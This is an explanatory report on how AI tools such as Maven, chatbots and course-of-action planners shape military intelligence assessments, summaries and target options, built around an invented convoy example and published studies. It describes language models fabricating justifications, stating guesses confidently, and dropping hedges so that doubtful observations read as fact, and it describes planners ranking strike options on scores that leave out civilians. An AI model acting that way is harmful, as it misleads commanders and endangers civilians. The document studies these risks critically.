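# How AI Shapes Military Assessments: Interpretation, Options, Risk and Confidence

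## What is a defence assessment, and where does AI enter it?

A defence assessment is a judgement about a military situation, such as what a ship carries or what an enemy intends, that staff prepare to inform a decision. Most address small questions, such as how many vehicles crossed a bridge overnight or whether a radar is working, but some lead to a strike. Over the past decade, armed forces, especially American ones, have started using AI to help produce these judgements. Software now searches intelligence, labels images, summarises documents, ranks targets and drafts plans. Software that uses AI to analyse information, make predictions or recommend actions for a human decision-maker is called an AI decision-support system.

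Decision-support systems predate the AI now used in them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates them to the 1970s, when engineers built them from elaborate decision trees. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), contrasts rule-based programs with machine learning. A rule-based program always gives the same output for the same input, so its users can predict and explain it, but it copes poorly with situations whose variables nobody could specify in advance. A machine-learning system builds its own rules from examples. After training on enough pictures that people have labelled "missile", for instance, it matches new objects against them. However, it can fail in ways no tester foresaw.

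### From the camera to the commander

In an invented case, a drone films fourteen vehicles at dusk on a road nine kilometres from a border, and nobody knows whose they are.

Before the drone filmed anything, a collection manager had chosen to send it to that road and not another. A signals unit recorded radio traffic nearby. Processing then makes the recordings usable. Screeners mark the vehicles and log the time and place, and linguists translate the radio calls. In the analysis step, an analyst compares the video with older imagery, the intercepts and whatever the unit knows about local traffic, and weighs whether the vehicles could be a supply column, refugees, smugglers or the front of an attack. The analyst writes a report, a senior colleague challenges it, and a briefer takes it to the commander, who may read only one paragraph. The commander then decides, with advice from operations,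 planning and legal staff, whether to keep watching, move troops, warn the other side or strike.

In practice, the steps don't always happen in that order. Collection often starts with a commander's question, and the drone goes back for another look when a report is doubtful. But at every step people discard most of the material, and those at later steps work with what is left.

Where the decision concerns targets, the path hardens into a procedure. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out the American version, following Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East):

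1. A commander asks for targeting options in specific scenarios.
2. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
5. The plans directorate converts the database into a war plan.
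6. Operations staff turn the plan into tasking orders for air units.

### Where the software comes in

AI first entered defence assessments through image recognition. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to find objects in drone video, because it was filming far more than its people could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, says five people could stare at drone feeds all day and still miss a lot. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Computer-vision models therefore review the images first and put a yellow box around each candidate object,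 and analysts check the labels. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

Data fusion combines reports from different sensors by place and time, usually on one map. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that his people used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. By 2024, CENTCOM's version of the Maven software drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS, citing Manson's book. Fusion involves judgement, because an analyst who sees the radio intercept and the fourteen vehicles at the same point on the map will tend to assume that they belong together.

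Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, added search and summarising. Analysts can now ask questions in ordinary language about a pile of documents or thousands of stored detections. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the US imagery intelligence agency, told Manson that the models can find patterns in those detections over time. He said they can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, which are possible plans for reaching a military objective.

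AI is also used in reporting. Since 7 July 2026, Marine units have had to file their operational reports through the Operational Data Integration Nexus, a tool inside Maven. Terrill (2026), in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*, explains that Marines enter structured data points where they used to write narrative, and AI tools combine the entries into a dashboard for commanders. This saves a lot of typing, but an observation that fits no field, such as drivers waving at the drone, may be less likely to be passed up the chain of command. Pentagon officials also use chatbots to generate reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*.

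The next stage is targeting and planning. According to Defense One, Maven cross-references open and classified information to propose targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage afterwards. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a detected target and compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank these options, and the user can order the strike from the same screen.

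### A score and a paragraph

An image classifier and a language model are both AI, and for the person at the screen they have little else in common.

A classifier works from a fixed list of labels, such as truck, tank, bus and person. It scores each region of a picture for each label, commonly between 0 and 1, and the software draws a box wherever the best score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. At a threshold of 0.5, the screen fills with boxes, many of them wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces the number of false boxes but leaves more real vehicles unmarked. If "ambulance" is not on the list, the software will give an ambulance another label on the list, such as truck, or leave it unmarked.

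A language model has no such list. It produces text one fragment at a time, calculating how probable each possible next fragment is given all the text so far, and then picking one. It can answer a question about the convoy with a paragraph that includes a cause, a motive, a comparison with last month and a recommendation.

The box draws analysts' attention to one place, and they may not look elsewhere. But they can check it in a second by seeing whether the truck is there. The paragraph shapes how readers interpret the evidence, and it is slow to check because they have to go back to each source to verify what it says and find what it leaves out. It can also give invented reasons, which a box with a score cannot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can mislead users by presenting wrong information confidently, fabricating justifications and making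 people readier to accept a bad recommendation.

The two also run in sequence. Palantir, the company that builds Maven's software, has described feeding detections from drone sensors to a language-model agent, which then generated recommendations about next steps. In such a chain, the language model can turn a detection scored 0.62 for "military truck" into the words "a military truck", leaving out the uncertainty before anyone reads the sentence.

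### Maven and the chatbots in late 2026

The Maven Smart System is map-based software that grew out of a programme called Project Maven. Google, the programme's first big partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, early users mostly saw Maven's detections inside the program they already used to watch drone footage. Much of the work now happens in the Maven Smart System itself. The Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

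The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a senior official said in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. He linked the rise to the war with Iran. Every US regional command has the system, and Rozouvan, in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, reports a rollout across NATO. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised staff at every level of the commands it covers, according to Vincent (2026), *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The system's uses have spread beyond intelligence and targeting to logistics, readiness and budgeting, Edwards (2026) reports in the article *Cameron Stanley*.

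AI is attractive because it lets a few people work quickly. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Stanley says Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war. That figure does not show how many of the assessments behind those strikes were right, and fewer people are left in the process who might notice a wrong one. CSIS holds that the software can speed up targeting without loss of analytical rigour, while Defense One argues that targeting in Iran was too fast for staff to verify. Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target, but how much else the human does depends on how the software is configured. Rozouvan, who talked to Palantir's representatives in May 2026, reported in *Special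 Report* that parts of the software can run automatically to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon.

The role of the language model inside Maven is less clear. Until this year the model was Claude, made by Anthropic. Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface, an add-on that helps to coordinate other models and does not itself recommend targets. Batir's account, which discusses adversary intent and courses of action, gives language models a larger role. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since an interface that phrases the answers is already doing some of the analyst's job. Claude's place in Maven is also in doubt. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed. In late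 August a federal judge ruled the designation illegal. The Marine Corps had said in March that it would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. CSIS found it unclear which other company's model, if any, would replace Claude.

Most military staff instead use AI through a chatbot portal called GenAI.mil. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok. All three are cleared for sensitive unclassified material, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. In September an official said more than 2 million people had used the portal in one week, Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, out of a workforce of about 3 million. Much of the work is routine paperwork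 in personnel, logistics and contracting, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, though the Pentagon also offers ChatGPT for planning and policy documents. Staff might well use the portal for an unclassified study of how much fuel a convoy needs, but they should never put classified drone footage of the convoy into it.

### What is the case, and what to do about it

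The commander has to work out what the fourteen vehicles are and decide what to do about them. Identifying them is a matter of inference, because there is a true answer and better evidence brings people closer to it. Evidence alone cannot settle what to do, because that also depends on what the commander is trying to achieve and which losses are acceptable. Two officers can agree that the convoy is probably carrying ammunition and still disagree about whether to strike it.

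AI can help with both inference and choice, and can mislead people in both. It can process far more material than any staff could, but an enemy may have planted some of that material. It is also better suited to some inferences than others. CSET distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a shell will land, from predictions about people, for which good models and direct data are lacking. No amount of computing can remove all uncertainty about what an enemy will do. When a force has to choose between options, software can calculate which one best serves a goal, once someone has stated the goal and decided how much each consideration counts.

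AI outputs often combine an inference about the situation with a judgement about what to do. The ICRC gives the example of systems expanding from classifying a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle to predicting with 85 per cent confidence that it is a threatening enemy tank and recommending long-range artillery as the best course of action. The prediction is an inference, but "best" is a value judgement that depends on weights the user may never have seen. A table that ranks weapons by time to strike also reflects a value judgement, because somebody decided that speed mattered enough to include. The ICRC worries that when one system merges many steps into one output, the human's role shrinks to approving or rejecting it. It holds that humans must make the legal determinations, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

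### Four effects on one convoy

Suppose the classifier labels the vehicles as military trucks, and a language model summarises the file as "probable resupply column moving towards the border".

The analyst, who might have started by wondering about refugees, now starts from resupply and hears an ambiguous radio call as a quartermaster's, which is a change in interpretation. The set of options also changes, because the planning tool lists three ways of striking the column and one of continuing to watch it, and nobody thinks of telephoning the other side's border command. The summary opens with ammunition reaching the front and mentions possible civilians in its last line. This affects risk salience, which is how strongly a risk stands out to the people judging the situation and can differ from how large the risk is. The staff's confidence rises because three products on the commander's desk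 agree, but it rises more than it should, since all three rest on the same video. These changes could all happen even if the trucks really were military.

Psychologists use the term framing for the effect that the wording, order or selection of information has on people's judgement. Mentioning the civilians in the last line is an example. Anchoring is the influence of a first answer or number on later judgements, as when the analyst keeps returning to "resupply" after the evidence for it has weakened.

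Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. People can follow wrong advice, or miss something because the system did not flag it, such as a vehicle the software left unmarked in an image. The ICRC notes that over-reliance is a particular danger when the output fits what the user already expected. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting or discounting algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. An officer who has seen the software mistake a bus for a missile launcher might ignore a later identification that is correct. Because both definitions depend on how good the advice is, an officer's agreement with the system is not enough to show whether the officer trusted it too much.

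## How does AI change what analysts see and how they interpret it?

An analyst who asks a chatbot about the fourteen vehicles gets back one paragraph. To produce it, the software searches documents, picks a few passages, perhaps merges them with sensor data, drops most of their content and rewords the rest. Any of these steps can change the meaning, even when every sentence in the paragraph is true.

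### Search and ranking

Older search tools match keywords. Those built around language models usually try to match meaning as well. They cut each document into passages of a few hundred words, and a model converts every passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The software converts the analyst's question in the same way and compares the two lists, commonly with this formula:

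similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's list of numbers and d is the passage's. The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the lists' lengths. A score near 1 means the passage closely resembles the question, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The language model receives only the best-scoring passages, often five or ten, and writes its answer from them.

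The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it is reliable or important. If an analyst asks what supplies the column is carrying, passages about fuel, ammunition and trucks rank highest, while an aid worker's email about families leaving a shelled town might rank fortieth. If the analyst asks who is in the vehicles, the same email might rank third. The first question assumed that the column was carrying supplies, so the search ranked passages about supplies highest. Repetition can also distort the results, because ten reports that all copy one original can take all ten places.

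Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* that AI triage could lead analysts to search the same material repeatedly and ignore the rest. They also worry that an expected and convenient answer could arrive so fast that nobody looks for alternatives. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the study. These warnings are informed opinion, based on interviews with 30 analysts and officials and an exercise with 16 senior officials. The study did not measure how often an AI ranking changes an assessment.

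Software can also rank incoming reports by urgency, and the wording of a report's title can affect its ranking. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of news headlines, found that a headline's framing changed how misleading and how severe four Chinese models judged it to be. When the models also received the article, the bias in their severity ratings fell by 54 to 80 per cent. A headquarters that uses AI to sort its inbox should therefore have it read whole reports, not only subject lines, though some of the bias would probably remain.

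### Fusion

Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite images, ships' tracking signals, social media posts and data from radar and acoustic detectors, according to Wood and colleagues. Some of its models identify vehicles and buildings in images, while others search text for hostile actors, locations and intent. The system can also alert users when conditions they have set are met. This description comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists tend to repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

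Any such system has to group observations of the same thing, commonly by linking those that are close enough in time and place. If the radio call near the convoy came from a farmhouse 300 metres off the road, a 500-metre limit would link it to the convoy, but a 200-metre limit would not. The limit therefore determines whether the analyst sees a convoy that uses a radio, and the analyst may not know that someone chose it.

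The system, or the analyst, also has to decide how much weight to give agreement between sources. Suppose the odds that the vehicles are military start at 1 to 1. A drone detection that is three times as likely if they are military as if they aren't moves the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A second, independent report of the same strength moves them to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. But if the second report is someone's summary of the same drone video, the estimate should stay at 75 per cent. Telling these cases apart requires provenance, the record of where information came from and what people or software did to it.

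Hughes and colleagues point out that one AI output may blend sources of unequal reliability, and that errors can build up when one model's output becomes another's input. Fusion can clearly mislead analysts in these ways, but few published studies measure its effect on them, so it is hard to say how often this happens in practice.

### What a summary leaves out

A hundred-word summary of a ten-page file has to omit nearly all of its detail. A language model writes the summary by generating words that are probable given the file and the instruction, normally without an explicit rule about what to keep, so there is no list of discarded points for an analyst to inspect.

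The closest civilian relative of a military situation report is the kind that aid agencies issue after a disaster. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 of these with 261 that AI models had written from the tweets posted on a single day. Kumar drew up 15 types of information that professional reports contain, such as casualties, road access and funding, and had other AI models judge how fully each report covered them. For Cyclone Idai in 2019, the best group of AI reports scored 0.827 out of 1 and the professional ones 0.821, which is a tie. (Other judging models put the professionals slightly ahead.)

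The AI reports looked complete, but across the three main disasters they contained only 5 to 11 per cent of the figures in the official reports of the same day. Between 85 and 90 per cent of the numbers in the AI reports matched numbers in the tweets, and nearly all the matches Kumar checked by hand were genuine, so the models had mostly not made their numbers up. The official figures were missing from the tweets, so a better model couldn't have found them there either. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI, because the professionals had sources it lacked. But a reader who sees only the finished report can't tell that a confidently worded section on casualties is based on whatever people happened to post that day.

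The AI reports also gave their date, issuing organisation, report number and authority less often than the professional reports did, in all 12 combinations of disaster and judging model. Kumar advises reviewers to check figures, dates and sources, because the headings will look fine.

AI rewriting also removes informal signs of a report's origin. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, says in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* that AI-written text "washes away signals about who the author is". Analysts use those signals. They learn, for example, that one patrol leader exaggerates and that another writes "some vehicles" when he hasn't counted. Once software has rewritten both men's reports in the same style, analysts can no longer use that knowledge.

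Military information often passes through several rewrites. For example, someone translates an intercept, a model summarises it, another model merges the summary with other reports, and a third drafts the briefing. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed texts through 100 successive AI rewrites and found that tentative claims tended to lose their qualifications. Asking the model to then present the result to a human reader recovered almost nothing, with the average number of surviving details going from 8.7 to 8.8. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mostly studied repeated translation, reports that adding languages or models to the chain often increased the distortion. Military reports go through far fewer than 100 rewrites, so the amount of loss in these experiments can't be used to estimate the loss in a chain of four. But in a chain of any length, later steps can't recover what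 an earlier step dropped.

### Hedges and tone

Summaries can easily lose hedges such as "possibly" or "we could not confirm", because deleting one shortens the sentence and leaves its subject intact. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for summaries that doctors use when handing over patients, sorts the outcomes in a way that would also suit military reports. An uncertain statement that survives in the summary can stay as uncertain as it was, become somewhat more certain, be stated as plain fact, or be hedged more than in the original.

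The most thorough measurements come from science. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers and looked for three changes: a statement about some cases becoming one about all of them, a past-tense finding becoming a present-tense one, and a finding becoming a recommendation. In a military summary, "three of the trucks carried passengers" could become "the trucks carry passengers", and "the road was clear at six" could become "the road is clear", which might get someone killed if conditions had changed by nine.

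For medical articles, the odds that a summary contained such a broad claim were nearly five times as high when AI wrote it as when an expert did (odds ratio 4.85, 95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds compared with a simple request. Models differed a lot, and the summaries by Claude models were not significantly broader than the original abstracts. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so Peters and Chin-Yee's rates are weak evidence about those in use now. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), still urges caution with ChatGPT-5 and suggests that models may overgeneralise because they rate sweeping claims as more credible than they should.

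Summarising can remove some expressions of doubt and leave others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese medical videos, found that summarising removed conversational hedges and made formal ones relatively more prominent. If the same happens with military reports, an intelligence officer's "we assess with low confidence" has a fair chance of surviving, but a private who saw the vehicle and said it "looked like a truck, I think, but it was getting dark" is more likely to have that doubt removed.

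AI can also make writing less definite. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment with essays on whether money buys happiness, in which heavy use of AI raised the share of essays taking no position by 68.9 per cent. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues found in *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) that news summaries by nine models drifted towards the political centre. An AI rewrite may therefore present a doubtful observation as fact and, in the next sentence, weaken a warning that its author meant seriously.

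In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that AI summaries changed the tone of the source text in 26.42 per cent of cases, averaged across the models they tested. An earlier draft, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, explains the method. The researchers had models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model then labelled each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted the pairs whose labels differed.

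The measure is crude because a wrong label on either text counts as a change of tone. The draft also shows that most changes were mild. In the news interviews, 7 to 9 per cent of summaries went from neutral to negative and 9 to 13 per cent from negative to neutral, depending on the model. Fewer than 1 per cent flipped between positive and negative. The models were mostly small or old, including GPT-3.5, so the finding that a quarter of summaries changed tone may not hold for current systems. Still, a busy officer may not open a threat report if the summary changes its tone from negative to neutral.

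### What comes first

Readers tend to give extra weight to what they meet first, and models can favour the beginning of a document when they choose what to include. To measure this, Alessa and colleagues cut each source into three equal parts and used embeddings to compare each part with the summary. They counted a summary as biased towards the start when

similarity to the beginning > similarity to the middle + 0.05

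In the published version, summaries focused on the beginning of the source text in 10.12 per cent of cases. Some were probably right to do so, because news items and military reports often put the main point first. The risk is greater with a patrol log, which is chronological. The first hour may be routine and the important sighting may come in the middle, where models are less accurate at finding answers, according to earlier research that the draft cites.

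### Filling the gaps

When a language model lacks evidence, it can continue with whatever text usually comes next. Nicholas Clark, a statistician and former special operations intelligence officer, gives an example in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2025). He typed "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cat" into Google, and its AI tool replied that the sentence contains every letter of the alphabet. That is true of the familiar version, which ends in "dog", but the version with "cat" has no d or g. The tool's answer followed the usual pattern despite the one word that was different. Intelligence analysts are often looking for exactly this kind of unusual detail.

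Clark also points out that such a tool gives no warning when it moves from well-supported statements to guesses. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each calculated given the parts before it. If each of ten words has a probability of 0.9, the chance of that exact sequence is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. This isn't the chance that the passage is true, since other wordings might mean the same thing. Chatbots don't usually display these probabilities, and every word appears in the same type. In the convoy example, a model may well write "resupply" when nothing in the file supports it, because text about covered trucks near a border is often about supplies.

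Recent events are a problem for a model that relies only on its training. In tests by Alessa and colleagues, models gave wrong answers to 60.33 per cent of questions about news from after their training ended. A system that searches current reports before answering should do much better, but it may still make up information it can't find.

### One report, two summaries

Suppose an observation post near the road sends this report about the convoy:

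> 18:40. Fourteen vehicles of mixed types were moving towards the border on the valley road. Nine had covered loads and we could not see under the covers. Two men in the lead vehicle had rifles, but many civilians here carry rifles. At least three vehicles carried passengers, possibly including children. One driver told our patrol they were leaving the town because of shelling. We could not check this. This morning another patrol saw fuel drums going onto similar trucks in the town. These may not be the same trucks.

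One summary of it might read:

> Fourteen vehicles are moving towards the border on the valley road, nine of them with covered loads. Two men with rifles are in the lead vehicle. This morning a patrol saw fuel drums going onto similar trucks in the town.

Another might read:

> Fourteen vehicles of mixed types are moving towards the border on the valley road. At least three carry passengers, possibly including children. One driver told a patrol that they were leaving the town because of shelling.

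Most people who read the first summary will picture a supply column, while most who read the second will picture refugees. A checker who compared either summary with the report sentence by sentence would still find support for every statement, and the second summary keeps a "possibly" from the report.

An analyst who has only the first summary can't discover what is missing from it. An otherwise identical report without the passengers or the driver's story could have produced the same summary, so the analyst can't tell which report the observation post sent. An omission is harder to catch than a false statement, which may contradict something else the analyst knows.

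If a summary doesn't mention children, the analyst can't conclude that the report didn't either, because the same language model may include them on one run and leave them out on the next. The omission would be informative if the analyst knew how the software selects details, for example that it always includes children when a report mentions them. The analyst could ask the model whether there were any civilians and would probably get a correct answer, but someone who is already picturing a supply column has little reason to ask.

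Commanders have always depended on other people's summaries, and human staff leave things out too. But a commander can learn one deputy's habits and can telephone the observation post. An AI model used at thousands of desks may repeat the same kind of omission at all of them.

### Do readers follow the wording?

The experiments that test this directly used members of the public, not intelligence analysts. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that Alessa and colleagues recruited 70 people to read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, against 52 per cent for those who read the originals. The gap is 32 percentage points, not "32 per cent more likely" as the university describes it. The researchers deliberately picked summaries that changed the tone drastically, such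 as from negative to positive, so the result shows the possible effect of a bad summary rather than a typical one.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more careful test in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They randomly assigned 1,912 US adults to read text from either Wikipedia or OpenAI's GPT-4o about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. The AI versions were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related political issues, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

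| Text | Average opinion | Effect size against Wikipedia (Cohen's d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no instruction to slant | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. An effect of 0.14 is small. A randomly chosen reader of the ordinary AI text would give a more liberal answer than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no effect. But nobody had asked for a slant in the AI text and its facts were correct, so the effect came from emphasis and wording alone.

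It's unclear how far this applies to a military staff. Shu and colleagues measured political opinions, which have no right answer, whereas the analyst's question about what is under the covers does have one. Training in weighing sources might protect analysts, though time pressure might make them more vulnerable.

Reading more of the underlying material might reduce the influence of wording, but the evidence is weak. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) gave students and models a choice between a safe option and a gamble, worded either as lives saved or as lives lost. Among students who had opened at most one information card, the share choosing the safe option differed by 19 percentage points between the two wordings. Those who had opened more showed no clear difference. However, the students chose how many cards to open, and careful people may both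 read more and resist wording better. Extra information did not reliably remove the effect in the models. With cards available, only 6 of 18 comparisons had a gap of 10 points or less, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points.

### The case for using AI anyway

Without AI, an analyst would leave most of the material unread. In a collection of a million documents, a search that misses a fifth of the relevant ones is still far better than having an analyst open the two hundred they have time for. Hughes and colleagues even argue that refusing to use AI risks breaching Britain's standards for intelligence assessment, which require analysis to be comprehensive. They cite a US estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) makes a similar case, because so much of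 what security agencies hold is unstructured text. It mentions a US Air Force task that took a language model 10 minutes instead of days of staff time.

AI summaries can also inform people well. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found in two experiments that people who read AI summaries of historical events scored higher on factual questions than those who read expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles. Several of the same researchers ran the study in which AI summaries shifted opinions. The two results are compatible, because clear, well-organised text is easier to remember and probably also more persuasive.

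The benefit depends on how long checking takes. Hughes and colleagues warn that corroborating AI outputs by hand could cancel out the time saved. The observation post's report is fewer than a hundred words long, so an analyst gains almost nothing from a summary of it. But no staff could read ten thousand such reports. If software finds the six about this road, the analyst can read those six in full.

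## How does AI change which courses of action are considered?

Once analysts report that the fourteen vehicles are probably a supply column, the staff have to propose what to do about them. A human staff commonly gives the commander about three courses of action. Software can produce hundreds, but the commander will still look at only a few, so which ones the commander considers depends heavily on how the software generates and selects them.

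### From an objective to a shortlist

Planning software generally works in four steps. A user states an objective, such as stopping an enemy column before it reaches the border, and constraints, such as which aircraft are available and which buildings are off limits. The software then generates candidate plans, scores each one, often by running it through a simulated battle, and shows the user the few with the highest scores.

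Some systems generate plans by searching through combinations. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish planner that places up to 16 platoons among 14 locations in the path of an advancing enemy. Ten platoons can be arranged in 14 to the tenth power, or about 289 billion, ways. The software starts with 256 arrangements spread across the possibilities, simulates the fighting for each, and makes new ones by altering or combining those that did well. The best of the 256 is 256 times as likely to be chosen for this as the worst. Each new arrangement that joins the pool replaces the worst one. With ten platoons, the planner simulates about 4,500 arrangements, or roughly one in every 64 million possible.

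A search like this is good at improving plans that already score well, but it may never test a good plan that resembles none of them. Schubert and colleagues also group similar plans, so a commander can compare a few different options instead of many versions of the same one.

Other systems have a language model write the plans. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a US Army Research Laboratory project, gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from Army doctrine, the positions of four bridges and a list of every unit on both sides. The mission was to cross a river, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective. Within seconds the model wrote several plans, each with an order for every friendly unit. The prompt required the plans to differ significantly, but it allowed only two kinds of order: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit. The plans could therefore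 differ in who attacked whom and over which bridge, but all of them were attacks. That suited the mission, though a system limited to those orders would not help a commander decide whether to attack at all.

### What the score leaves out

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II and scored them like this:

score = 10 × (units advancing over bridges + enemy units destroyed − units retreating over bridges − friendly units lost)

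Under this rule, losing a friendly unit cancels out destroying an enemy one. A plan that gets ten units across, destroys twelve and loses eight scores 140. A plan that gets eight across, destroys six and loses one scores 130. The first plan ranks higher, though many commanders would prefer the second.

In the experiment, after two rounds of human suggestions, the best version of COA-GPT scored only 3.4 per cent below a human expert, but COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than those of the expert or the other AI methods. Goecks and Waytowich suspect that this was because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, while the others could change their orders throughout the battle. We know about the losses only because the researchers reported them separately from the score. The experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model, and the Army has kept developing the system. It took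 COA-GPT to a large exercise in California in July 2026, where leaders could show their intentions by drawing on a shared map, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), which gave no performance results.

Civilians don't appear in the StarCraft score at all, and neither does ammunition. A ranking is a calculation on whatever quantities someone has put into it, so a quantity that nobody included cannot change the order. (It may happen to go along with one that is included, as when the slower plan is also the safer one, but that is luck.) Suppose a planning tool for the convoy uses this invented formula, with each factor running from 0 to 1:

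score = 0.5 × effect on the column + 0.3 × speed + 0.2 × safety of own troops

The last column of the table subtracts 0.5 × the risk to civilians.

| Option | Effect | Speed | Safety | Score | Risk to civilians | Score counting civilians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air strike | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Artillery | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Roadblock | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
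| Keep watching | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.0 | 0.55 |

If the tool shows only the top two options, the commander sees an air strike and artillery under the first formula, but a roadblock and continued watching under the second, even though the facts on the road are the same. The weight given to a factor also matters. If the formula subtracted only 0.2 × the risk to civilians, the air strike and artillery would still come first and second.

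Real planning systems also leave out relevant factors. The Swedish system disregards terrain and weather, as Schubert and colleagues acknowledge, so it would rank the same arrangement first in clear weather and in fog. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes comparing plans by probability of success, expected damage and reliability. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military language models, warns that optimising for enemy casualties or captured territory could repeat the errors of past wars of attrition.

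The tool builds its options from actions the force's own units can take. This excludes a telephone call to the other side's border command before the scoring begins, so no change to the weights would add it to the table.

### The first two DASH experiments

Most of the publicly available data on AI-generated options comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each experiment, software teams gathered in Las Vegas for about two weeks to build tools, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room, tested them in a simulated conflict.

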